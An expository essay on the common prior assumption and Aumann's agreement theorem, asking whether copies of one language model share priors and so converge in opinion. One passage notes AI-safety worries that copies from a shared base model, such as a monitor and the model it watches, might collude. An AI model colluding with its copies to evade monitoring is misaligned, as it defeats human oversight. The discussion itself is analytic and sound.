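# The common prior assumption and whether AI copies from one base model share priors

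## What is a prior, and which AI copies might share one?

Much economic theory about people with different information assumes that rational agents begin with the same probabilities, so any disagreement between them comes from what each has learned since. This is the common prior assumption, which economists also call Harsanyi's doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It is easy to doubt for humans, since no two have had the same upbringing. It looks more natural for AI systems, because a company can run thousands of copies of one language model at once, all storing exactly the same numbers in their networks. If such copies have a common prior, and still have one after different reading and different training, their opinions may differ little once they share what they know.

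### Priors, evidence and posteriors

A state of the world is one way things could be, specified in every detail relevant to the question. In probability theory, a claim is the set of states in which it is true. An agent divides a total probability of 1 among the states, and its probability for a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the states in that set.

Suppose Ruth wants to buy a used car whose gearbox may be faulty. A mechanic will run a test, and the car will pass or fail. That makes four states, and Ruth gives them these probabilities:

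| | Car fails the test | Car passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox faulty | 15% | 5% |
| Gearbox sound | 20% | 60% |

The four numbers are her prior, meaning her probabilities before she takes account of the test result. Her prior probability of a faulty gearbox is 20%. The car then fails the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how she should update, which is called conditioning or conditionalization. She sets the probability of every state that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The 15% and 20% become 43% and 57%, so her posterior, the probability after conditioning, is 43% for a faulty gearbox. In general, the probability of a claim X after learning E is P(X and E) / P(E), which here is 0.15 / 0.35. She uses the same factor for both remaining states because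 the car fails the test in each of them, so the result gives her no reason to change their ratio.

Omar starts from the same four numbers. He takes the car to a different mechanic for the same kind of test, and it passes. His posterior is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. It differs greatly from Ruth's only because they have different information.

Ines saw the same failed test as Ruth and trusts it just as much, but she began at 50% and ends at 75%. Her estimate differs from Ruth's only because their priors differ.

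Log odds make the two cases easier to compare. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, and log odds are the logarithm of that number. Ruth's prior odds were 1 to 4. A failed test is three times as likely with a faulty gearbox as with a sound one (75% against 25%), so the failure multiplies her odds by three, to 3 to 4. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the failure adds 1.10 to each woman's log odds, moving Ruth from −1.39 to −0.29 and Ines from 0 to 1.10. The gap between them stays at 1.39. In percentage points, the gap would grow from 30 to 32 after a failure or shrink to 17 after a pass, even though neither result brings their log odds closer together.

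That result depends on both women reading the test in the same way. A prior covers the whole table, including how the test relates to the gearbox, not just the 20% figure. A fourth buyer could agree with Ruth on the 20% but think the test worthless, and so stay at 20% after the failure. His prior would have differed from hers all along, but asking about the gearbox beforehand would not have revealed the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example. After a hundred black ravens and no exceptions, the rules of probability and conditioning do not settle whether to become more confident that the next raven will be black, because coherent priors differ on this. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule to keep out bias, but they have not found an uncontroversial one.

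A prior is also relative to the evidence being considered. Ines may have started at 50% because her last car of this make broke down. In that case, her prior for today's test is a posterior from older evidence, and part of the apparent difference in priors was a difference in information. The same ambiguity applies to language models, because their whole training is in some sense older evidence.

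The model in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) gives each agent a probability function over the states and a division of the states into cells. The division represents the agent's information: the agent can tell two states apart exactly when they are in different cells. The agents have a common prior if all their probability functions are equal. Ruth shares a prior with Omar but not with Ines.

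### The range of opinion

Ruth, Omar and Ines, when asked about the gearbox, answer 43%, 8% and 75%. Averaging their answers into a group opinion gives 42%, but this doesn't show how far apart they are, since the average would also be 42% if all three had said 42%.

The alternative is to keep the whole set of opinions and report the range of opinion from lowest to highest, here 8% to 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens such a set of probability functions to a committee with one function per member, and calls the two ends of the range the lower and upper envelopes. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a set represents a group in conflict better than any single number.

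A less obvious problem with averaging is that it can make one claim count as evidence for another when every member of the group regards the two as independent, meaning that learning one tells them nothing about the other. Suppose one member gives claims X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, and another gives them 2/3 each. Because both members regard the claims as independent, they give "X and Y" probabilities of 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the averaged probabilities of X and of Y are both 1/2, so independence would require 1/4 for "X and Y". The averaged opinion therefore treats X as evidence for Y. Other rules for combining opinions avoid this defect but have others. Elkin and Pettigrew survey the averaging rules, the rules that multiply probabilities, and the approach that keeps a set.

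A range does not show why its ends differ. If Ruth and Omar tell each other their results, each has one failure and one pass. Assuming that the mechanics err independently, the two results cancel and both people return to 20%, so their range shrinks to a single point. Ines, hearing the same two results, goes back to 50% and stays there. Conversation can, at least in principle, remove a difference in information, but a difference in priors remains if the parties only share evidence and condition on it. A shared prior might therefore make the range small, but it would not make the shared answer right. If 20% was a foolish place to start, Ruth and Omar are both wrong, and their narrow range falsely reassures an outsider.

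### What can differ between two runs of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine this calculation. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over an enormous body of text so that the network gives high probability to whatever token came next. The result is a base model, which will continue any kind of text. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model their own identity, describes the later stages of training as turning this general predictor into one that mostly predicts how a particular character, the helpful assistant, would respond. Fine-tuning is this kind of further training, on selected examples or by reward, and it changes the weights.

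After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the context changes. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. Stored memory usually consists of notes that software saves outside the network and inserts into the context later. Two copies with identical weights and an identical context can still write different answers, because the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

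Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, call a set of weights a model, and the weights together with a particular context an instance. They expected instances of one model to have similar beliefs, because much of what a model knows comes from training, but not identical ones, because contexts differ and because, before answering, modern models write out reasoning that varies randomly. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, they gave a model a case (for example, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf), had it write five separate passages of reasoning, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. Across two models and three subject areas, differences between the passages typically accounted for about half of the variance in the answers to a given case.

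That figure is a share of the spread, so it doesn't show whether the spread was wide or narrow. Smolin and Wilder also found that answers given after one passage usually still helped to predict decisions made after a different one, which suggests that the instances had a good deal of belief in common. But the finding about the spread doesn't fit neatly into the division between Omar and Ines, because the instances all had the same weights and the same facts and differed in text they had produced themselves.

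### Senses in which two AIs are the same

People who work on AI safety often ask whether two systems are "the same AI", mostly because they worry that copies might collude. For example, a developer may use one model to monitor another when both were fine-tuned from the same base model. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, which Vivek Hebbar published on the AI Alignment Forum in June 2024, distinguishes several meanings of the phrase.

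Some kinds of identity between AI systems concern their weights. Two systems have the same pretrain identity if they come from one pretraining run, whatever happened to them later. They have the same parameter identity only if their weights are equal. A monitor and the model it watches can have the same pretrain identity but different parameter identities.

Other senses concern the circumstances of a run. Two outputs may come from runs that share context or a bank of stored notes. They may also share activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it reads. If a developer has a model write some code and then adds a prompt at the end to look for security flaws, the critique draws on the same activations that produced the code. If the developer instead puts a new instruction at the start, the activations change, even though the weights and nearly all of the text stay the same.

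The post also counts shared reward and shared role in training. Developers can train a single set of weights to argue in some contexts and judge in others, and if the model can tell the contexts apart, it may come to behave like two agents. This sense is troublesome for the common prior assumption because a line of context that assigns the role of judge could shift the probability the model gives to the disputed claim, even though the line contains no fact about that claim.

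There is no settled view of what counts as the agent. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that a user talks to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he ties this quasi-agent to a conversation's memory thread rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On his view, two conversations involve two agents that originate from the same weights. *The Artificial Self* lists other candidates, including the character that the model plays and the collective of all instances running at once. If the collective is the agent, the question of a common prior does not arise, because there is only one agent, with its information scattered across instances.

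For questions about priors, it makes sense to treat each running copy as an agent and to group comparisons between agents by what those agents have in common.

| Agents compared | What they share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Pretraining and all weights | Context, stored memory, random sampling |
| Sibling models | Pretraining | Weights after fine-tuning, context, memory, sampling |
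| Separately pretrained models | Perhaps much of the training text | The pretraining run and everything after it |
| Subagents inside one network | The network and the text it is reading | The probabilities that a theory ascribes to each part |

Subagents need more explanation because nobody can just start one up and question it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treat a network's output as a compromise among several internal agents, each of them a probability distribution over outcomes. The compromise is a logarithmic pool, which raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities of all outcomes total 1. For a yes-or-no claim, this is a weighted average of the agents' log odds. Two equally weighted subagents at 20% and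 50% would produce a network at 33%.

The theory scores each subagent's welfare by the logarithm of the probability that the subagent gives to an outcome. Lee and colleagues prove that if two subagents assign different probabilities to a yes-or-no question, pooling them cannot make one subagent better off than it would be alone without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, every subagent can gain. So the theory allows for lasting internal differences on questions with three or more outcomes, the sort for which one would want a range of opinion. Many different sets of subagents yield the same pooled output, however, so one cannot tell from the formula alone which of them, if any, a trained network contains. Also, a distribution in this theory represents both what a subagent favours and what it expects, whereas a prior in the economists' sense represents only belief.

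The comparisons do not fit neatly with the example of the car buyers. Two copies that have read different documents are like Ruth and Omar. Sibling models are more like Ruth and Ines, but models also learn from their fine-tuning data. If training works enough like conditioning, one could describe both siblings as having updated a single prior on different evidence. An assigned role or a random stretch of reasoning gives a model no information about the claim, yet may change its opinion. The main question is which differences between such agents are differences in information and which are differences in priors.

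## What follows if two agents share a prior?

Ruth and Omar ended up at 43% and 8% on the gearbox because they had seen different tests. Suppose they tell each other their percentages but not their test results. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal, even if they are based on different information. So if Ruth and Omar share a prior, they can't stay at 43% and 8% once those percentages are common knowledge, even though neither knows what the other's tests showed.

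Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. If they watch an event together and see each other watching, the event becomes common knowledge. Aumann says that two people's posteriors also become common knowledge when they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other.

### Partitions, the meet and the proof

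An agent's information partition is the division of the states into cells described earlier. The meet of two agents' partitions is the finest partition in which every cell is both a union of the first agent's cells and a union of the second agent's cells.

To find the cell of the meet that contains the true state, we start with that state and add every state that Ruth cannot tell apart from it. We then add every state that Omar cannot tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating between Ruth and Omar until a round adds no new states. Each round corresponds to one more layer of "she knows that he knows". A claim is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state in the cell.

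Let A be the claim, M the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and q and r Ruth's and Omar's posteriors for A.

1. M consists of whole cells of Ruth's partition, which do not overlap. Call them C₁, C₂ and so on.
2. Ruth's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q in every one of these cells. That means P(A and C₁) = q × P(C₁), and likewise for the others.
3. Adding up these equations gives P(A and M) = q × P(M).
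4. M also consists of whole cells of Omar's partition, so by the same steps P(A and M) = r × P(M). Since P(M) is above zero, q = r.

Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the framework. The proof uses the common prior in the last step. If Ruth and Omar had different functions P, the two equations would be about different quantities and would not imply that their posteriors are equal.

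### An example with four states

Two people who share a prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, which we can treat as drawing card a, b, c or d. The claim is that the card is a or d. Ruth learns whether the card is in {a, b} or {c, d}. Omar learns only whether it is d, so he can't tell a, b and c apart.

The actual card is a. Ruth's cell is {a, b}, so she gives the claim probability 1/2. Omar's cell is {a, b, c}, so he gives it 1/3. Ruth knows that Omar gives it 1/3, because he would do so whether the card was a or b. Omar knows that Ruth gives it 1/2, because she would do so with any card. Each therefore knows the other's posterior, but their posteriors still differ.

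Omar's posterior isn't common knowledge, though. As far as he knows, the card could be c, in which case Ruth wouldn't know whether it was c or d, and so whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. He therefore doesn't know that she knows his posterior. Finding the meet links a to b, b to c, and c to d, so the relevant cell contains all four cards, and Omar's posterior is not the same for all of them.

If the two now take turns announcing their posteriors, the disagreement disappears.

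| Announcement | What the listener can rule out | Ruth's posterior afterwards | Omar's posterior afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 with any card | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Omar: 1/3 | Card d, with which he would have said 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ruth: 1/2 | Card c, with which she would now say 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ruth says the same number twice, but Omar learns something only the second time. By then they both know that card d is out, so if she had been holding the pair {c, d}, she would have had to change her answer.

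### Agreement through dialogue

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) call this back-and-forth a Bayesian dialogue in *Rational Dialogues*. They had proved four decades earlier that such a dialogue always ends with the speakers in agreement. The argument is short when the number of states is finite. Whenever a listener learns something from an announcement, one of the listener's cells splits, and a finite set can be split only finitely many times. Once nobody can learn anything from a further announcement, the posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, they are equal.

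Two agents who share a prior may exchange posteriors many times before either moves toward agreement. For any number n, *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) constructs a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. An observer who stopped the conversation early would see two agents who had heard each other's posteriors and not changed their own.

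A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence produced it. Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias, where two people start by treating every bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin four times, and one sees three heads while the other sees one. Their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. But a single toss that came up heads would also have produced 2/3. Neither knows how many tosses the other has made, so each may give more weight to their own, and exchanging numbers once may not make their posteriors equal. But by the theorem, their posteriors must eventually become equal if they keep announcing and revising them.

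The two agents may agree on a posterior other than the one their pooled information would give. Suppose Ruth sees one fair coin, Omar sees another, and the claim is that the two coins match. Each assigns the claim a probability of 1/2 whatever they see, and this is common knowledge from the start, so exchanging posteriors tells them nothing. If they had simply said "heads" or "tails", both would have been certain whether the coins matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis acknowledged that this can happen, but they showed that it is rare. With probability 1, their process reaches the pooled answer in one step.

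Bending the coins slightly shows why. If the first lands heads 51% of the time and the second 52%, then Ruth says 52% after seeing heads and 48% after seeing tails, so Omar can tell which she saw. This works only if the speakers calculate exactly and don't round. If Ruth says "about half" in both cases, Omar learns nothing from her answer, so the exceptional cases may be more common in practice than the mathematics suggests.

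### How many messages it takes

Two agents who share a prior must eventually agree if they keep talking, but this could take longer than their lifetimes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had conjectured that this was why honest, rational people disagree, but he disproved it in his 2005 paper *The Complexity of Agreement*.

Aaronson defined approximate agreement as the two estimates lying within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability comes from the shared prior. The agents can reach it with at most 1/(δε²) messages. They need at most 1,000 messages to come within 10 percentage points with probability 90%, and at most 64 to come within 25 points with probability 75%. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know.

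The proof uses the average, over all states, of the square of an agent's estimate. When Ruth announces her estimate to Omar, he knows everything her number conveys plus whatever he knew already. Averaged over the cases in which she would announce that number, his new estimate must equal hers. His average square therefore exceeds hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this average squared difference is more than δε², so each message sent while they disagree this much raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can never exceed 1, and at most 1/(δε²) such messages can be sent.

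The agents also don't need to send long numbers. In another version, each agent says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an eavesdropper with the same prior would expect after hearing the conversation so far. The number of messages then grows at the same rate, though with a much larger constant. For a network of N agents, the number of messages is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the greatest number of links separating any two agents.

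Aaronson also points out how strange a conversation under a common prior would be. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, tells him 90%. She should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. It may be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she cannot predict whether it will be above or below her own. People don't argue like this, which gives us a practical test. If one agent can reliably predict that the other's estimate will stay below its own after the other hears it, the two are not Bayesians with a commonly known prior.

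Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is not practical. His bound also doesn't guarantee that the agents' estimates are accurate. Two agents who ignored their evidence and always said 1/2 would agree without any discussion. The probability 1 − δ is measured by the agents' own prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, the conversation may go on much longer than they expect. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) accordingly states the assumption as a "common and correct prior". *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists several questions that Aaronson's result leaves open, including when the agreed estimate will be roughly accurate.

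### Betting against someone with the same prior

If a shared prior rules out open disagreement, it should also rule out bets that rest on disagreement. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982, now known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose traders have a common prior, dislike risk, and have already made every worthwhile exchange before receiving private news. If it is then common knowledge that everyone is willing to accept a further trade, nobody can expect to gain from it.

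For a simple bet, the reasoning is the same as in Aumann's proof. One side wins what the other loses, so under a shared prior, their expected gains over M add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

The four-card example shows how a bet can fail when each side draws inferences from the other's willingness to trade. Ruth thinks the probability that the card is a or d is 1/2, so she would pay 42 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Omar thinks the probability is 1/3, so he would sell her the ticket at that price. But Ruth can infer from his willingness to sell that the card isn't d. If she had the pair {c, d}, she would then know that the card was c and the ticket worthless, and she would back out. So if she still wants to buy, Omar can infer that the card is a or b. The ticket is then worth 50 cents to him as well, and he withdraws.

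Because of the condition about earlier exchanges, the theorem does not rule out trade to reduce risk when the opportunity for it is new. A farmer who sells wheat in advance to protect against a fall in price, for example, has a reason to trade without thinking that the buyer is wrong. The theorem does rule out trade between people who each expect to profit at the other's expense when both know this about each other.

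### Dropping the common prior

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2025) thinks it is too strong to assume that a person and an AI system, or even two people, share a prior. He therefore studies agents who start from different priors and must approximately agree, in Aaronson's sense, on several questions. For two agents and one question, his upper bound on the number of messages is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. For N agents and M questions, the bound is of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

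The new term, D, is the number of states, which can exceed a billion for a question that depends on just 30 yes-or-no facts. With a common prior, the size of the state space made no difference. Nayebi also proves that in some cases any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. No protocol can be quick in those cases if the number of questions or agents is exponentially large. He reports further exponential slowdowns for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages.

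His agents first exchange estimates until their partitions are so fine that a single prior could have produced all their current posteriors. They then adopt that prior, which need not be one that any of them started with, and continue as in Aaronson's dialogue.

The first stage does not seem to work for Ruth and Ines, who saw the same failed test and stand at 43% and 75%. Nayebi's proof relies on a lemma that agents who still disagree must soon learn something from each other's messages. But Ruth and Ines have identical partitions, so Ruth can learn from Ines's number only that the test failed, which she already knows, and no cell splits however long they talk. No single prior could give both 43% and 75% after the same evidence. The bound makes sense for agents whose information differs enough that they can refine it by talking until a common prior fits.

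### What the agents must know about each other

Two agents can have the same prior and still openly disagree. Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), explains that Aumann's model assumes more than a shared prior. Aumann specified one prior for all the states, and in such a model whatever holds in every state is common knowledge. His agents therefore commonly know which prior they share and that each of them conditions on it. Lederman relaxes these conditions one at a time and each time finds agents who agree to disagree.

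In his first example, someone rolls a die, and the claim is that the number is even. One agent, Evens, has a prior of 1/6 on every number. She learns whether the number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so she always gives the claim a probability of 1/2. The other, Odds, learns whether the number is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If it is in the low half, his prior is the same as hers. If it is in the high half, his prior puts 4/9 on the number 5 and 1/9 on each of the others. Either way, he gives the claim a probability of 1/3. Both posteriors are common knowledge because neither varies with the roll.

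If the number is 1, Evens and Odds have the same prior and both condition on it correctly, yet their posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3, and further announcements won't change them. Odds cannot rule out 3. If the number were 3, Evens could not rule out 4, and if it were 4, Odds would have had the other prior. The mere possibility of a different prior, two steps away in what they know about each other, is enough to sustain their disagreement.

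Two agents can still disagree even if they commonly know that their priors are equal. In the next example, Leo and Ulrich have the same prior in every state, but which prior they share depends on the state. Their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2. This case matters for AI copies, which might be told that they have identical weights without being able to say what prior, if any, those weights amount to.

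Lederman's other cases concern how agents learn. In one, Arnheim and Diotima know exactly which prior they share, and both condition on it in the actual state, but Diotima would not have done so in some other states. They disagree, assigning probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. In another, Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres. If it measures 10 by 10, she cannot exclude 10.5 by 10.5, and if it had measured 10.5 by 10.5, she could not have excluded 10 by 11. The sets of states she cannot exclude therefore overlap, so the sum in the third step of the proof no longer works. She always assigns probability 1/2 to the rectangle being one of the extreme sizes, while Walter, who sees nothing, assigns 5/8. Clarisse sometimes knows something without knowing that she knows it, which is enough to make this disagreement possible.

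The last case is the simplest. One agent is rightly certain of a claim. The other thinks the first might have become certain by mistake, and so gives the claim a probability below 1. Neither believes anything false, and they still disagree even though each knows the other's position. Lederman thinks this is perhaps the most intuitive way for rational people to agree to disagree, and it is surely the most common. When one copy of a language model reports what it read in a document, another copy must likewise decide whether to allow for the possibility that the first is mistaken.

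Stephen Morris and other economists have argued that people who disagree in public must have different priors, since people with a common prior could not. Lederman's cases show that this inference fails. They are a weaker objection to the idea that sharing a prior brings opinions together, because in most of them the agents exchange only probabilities. If Evens tells Odds that the number is in {1, 2} and he believes her, they both condition the same prior on the same facts and arrive at 1/2, without needing to know anything about each other's priors. Leo and Ulrich could do the same, and so could Arnheim and Diotima in their actual state. The agent who suspects a mistake is an exception, since he would doubt the evidence. Agents therefore need to meet far fewer conditions when they exchange evidence than when they exchange opinions, but they have to be able to state their evidence and trust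 each other's.

Lederman also mentions agents who have a set of priors instead of one. The theorem then applies to each prior separately. If the posterior that each prior yields for each agent is common knowledge, the two agents have the same range of probabilities, though that range may be wide. Common knowledge of only the ends of each agent's range isn't enough, because which prior gives the upper end may depend on what the agent has seen.

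### Claims about which copy one is

Suppose a developer starts two copies of a model, one in slot A and one in slot B, and each copy, after reading an ambiguous log, gives 70% to "I am the first copy". The copies disagree even though their numbers match, because the one in slot A thinks it 70% likely that the slot A copy came first, and the one in slot B thinks it only 30% likely. They would have agreed if the copy in slot A had answered 70% and the copy in slot B had answered 30%.

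In Aumann's framework, a claim is a set of states, so in any given state it is true for everyone or false for everyone. "I am the first copy" is true when one copy says it and false when the other says it in the same state. It therefore corresponds to no set of states and cannot serve as the A in Aumann's proof. Philosophers call such claims self-locating. Lederman notes that identifying what people believe with sets of states is controversial, and he adopts it as an idealization.

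One can often translate a claim like "I came first" into an ordinary claim, such as "The copy in slot A came first," to which the theorem applies. But the translation is useful to a copy only if it knows which slot it is in. Two copies with identical contexts may each know every relevant fact about the servers and still not know which of the two it is. Describing that uncertainty requires possibilities finer than states, each consisting of a state and a position within it. Lederman sketches a similar extension for time, using pairs of a world and a moment, though in its simplest version the agents always know what time it is.

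Agents who are unsure of their position need a rule for dividing probability among the positions they might occupy, and there is no agreed rule. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin. On heads she runs a copy in one of two slots, chosen at random, and on tails she runs a copy in both. An inspector who knows this opens a slot at random and finds a copy running. He was certain to find one if the coin landed tails but had only an even chance if it landed heads, so his probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

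"Thirders", a name from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, hold that the copy he has found should already have given heads a probability of 1/3, because tails makes for twice as many copies. "Halfers" hold that it should have given heads 1/2, because it was certain that at least one copy would run. The inspector's visit need not change either answer, because the copy can reason that he had an even chance of opening its slot whichever way the coin fell. A thirder copy then agrees with the inspector, but a halfer copy stays at 1/2 even after it and the inspector have told each other everything they know. The philosopher John Pittard argued from a related case in *When Beauties Disagree* (2015) that halfers must accept that people who have shared all their evidence can rationally disagree.

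The copy and the inspector both began by believing that the coin was fair. The claim they disagree about does not contain the word "I", so a developer cannot always avoid such disagreements by wording questions impersonally.

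## Why did economists assume a common prior, and was it justified?

The common prior became standard in economics as part of the solution to a technical problem. Until the 1960s, game theorists worked almost entirely on games in which every player knows the rules, including what every other player stands to gain. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, pointed out that people in business, politics and war often lack this knowledge. He thought theorists had made little progress on games in which players lack it because these games seemed to lead to an infinite regress.

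In one of his examples, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, because that belief will influence the second firm's price. It depends, too, on what the first firm thinks the second firm thinks the first firm believes, and so on without end. Each layer after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions that could make up the layer below. With ten players instead of two, each player has to form 9 beliefs in the first layer and 81 in the second.

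### Types drawn from one distribution

Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery held before the game starts. The lottery gives each player a type, which describes everything that player privately knows, including its own costs and whatever it has found out about its rivals. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows how likely the lottery was to produce each combination of types. These probabilities are the common prior. For the two firms, they might be as follows.

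| | Second firm has low costs | Second firm has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| First firm has low costs | 40% | 10% |
| First firm has high costs | 10% | 40% |

If the first firm has low costs, it thinks its rival is 80% likely to have low costs too (0.40 / 0.50). The table also gives the second layer, which is what the first firm believes about its rival's belief. A low-cost rival would think the first firm 80% likely to have low costs, and a high-cost rival would think it 20% likely. The low-cost first firm gives these two cases probabilities of 80% and 20%, so on average it expects its rival's probability to be 68%. The same method gives every later layer, so the table's four numbers replace an infinite sequence of distributions.

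This turned a game with an unfamiliar kind of uncertainty into one that game theorists could analyse with existing methods. Harsanyi argued that the two games are equivalent for a Bayesian player, because she uses her own probabilities just as she would use known frequencies with the same values.

The exchange works only if a single table of probabilities yields the beliefs of every type. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent. If the low-cost second firm put the chance that its rival has low costs at 50% instead of 80%, and every other type's beliefs stayed the same, no table would produce all four sets of beliefs.

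In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, published in 1968, Harsanyi argued that analysts should use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to. This is advice about where to start, and it leaves open whether rational people can have inconsistent beliefs. He also discussed spurious inconsistencies. For example, the second firm might say 50% because it has read a trade report that the analyst left out. Once the analyst includes the report in the description of the firm's type, the beliefs may fit one table. This is sensible to check, but anyone determined to save the common prior could always suppose there is another unseen report.

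Harsanyi didn't need the common prior to end the regress. Reinhard Selten suggested a version to him in which every possible type is a separate player, who chooses a strategy before a lottery picks the types that will play. Harsanyi noted that this version still works when no single table fits all the types' beliefs. Each type needs some belief about the other players' types, but those beliefs can come from different tables. The common prior made the analysis simpler, but drawing conclusions about rational people from it required some other justification.

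### What Aumann did with the assumption

In his 1976 paper on agreement, Aumann credited Harsanyi with tracing differences in probability to differences in information. He defended the idea at greater length in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), where he wrote that people with different information may reasonably have different probabilities, but that there is "no rational basis" for a difference between people who have always had exactly the same information. This is a claim about what rationality requires, so it is much stronger than Harsanyi's advice to analysts.

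Aumann used the assumption to answer the old question of why rational players should end up in any kind of equilibrium. He had in mind a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing, and each can yield or go. The first number in each pair is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

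A mediator picks one of the three outcomes that avoid a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. Neither can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver earns 5 on average. If they randomized independently instead, the best equilibrium with equal payoffs would give each driver 4⅔ on average.

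Aumann's theorem needs no mediator. A state now describes everything, including what each player will do, and in every state each player chooses the best action given the cell that player is in. No change of action therefore has a positive expected gain in any cell, or on average across the cells, weighted by their probabilities. When all players have the same prior, these averages use the same probabilities, and this is exactly the definition of a correlated equilibrium, with the prior in place of the mediator's lottery.

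If the priors differ, no single lottery can serve this purpose, and rational players can behave very strangely. Aumann gives a game in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. The table shows the row player's winnings.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can secure 1 by playing top, and the column player can avoid losing more than 1 by playing left. With a common prior, the only possible result is that the row player wins 1. Suppose instead that both give up these safe actions. The row player sees a 2/3 chance of landing on a 9, and the column player sees a 2/3 chance of landing on a −9. Each expects to win 3 from the other, so neither sees a reason to change. Aumann found that separate priors allow almost any outcome in most games, and he took this as a reason economists had avoided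 them.

### Why may tastes differ but not probabilities?

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a person's utilities and their probabilities from their choices. Economists accepted that utilities differ between people, and Aumann asked why they had not accepted the same about probabilities. Morris (1995) took up the question in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* because he found the usual answers weak.

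Aumann argued that tastes are personal by nature, whereas probabilities can be biased. We criticize people for wishful thinking, and we ask experts how likely something is but not what we ought to enjoy. This seems right, but it shows only that some probabilities are worse than others. Two forecasters might both avoid wishful thinking and still disagree on the chance of rain.

*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) reports Morris's view that most defences of the assumption are really about convenience. One such defence is that economists could explain anything without the assumption. If someone pays too much for a share, for example, the economist can assume she had an optimistic prior. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) makes a version of this complaint, that models with different priors impose "virtually no discipline"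 on how different agents' beliefs relate to one another.

The reply is that economists could also explain any purchase by inventing a taste for it, yet they still allow tastes to differ. To avoid this, they limit which tastes they assume and check them against behaviour, and they could do the same with priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, by the game theorist Ziv Hellman, follows Morris in denying that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

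Aumann's agreement theorem gives an example of the discipline that remains. The first half of its proof shows that a posterior that is common knowledge equals the agent's prior conditioned on M, the set of states that common knowledge leaves open. If Ruth's and Ines's posteriors are common knowledge, they can therefore differ only by as much as their priors do once both are conditioned on M. If that difference is five percentage points, Ruth and Ines can openly disagree by only five points. So a small departure from a common prior allows only small disagreements about the claims to which the theorem applies.

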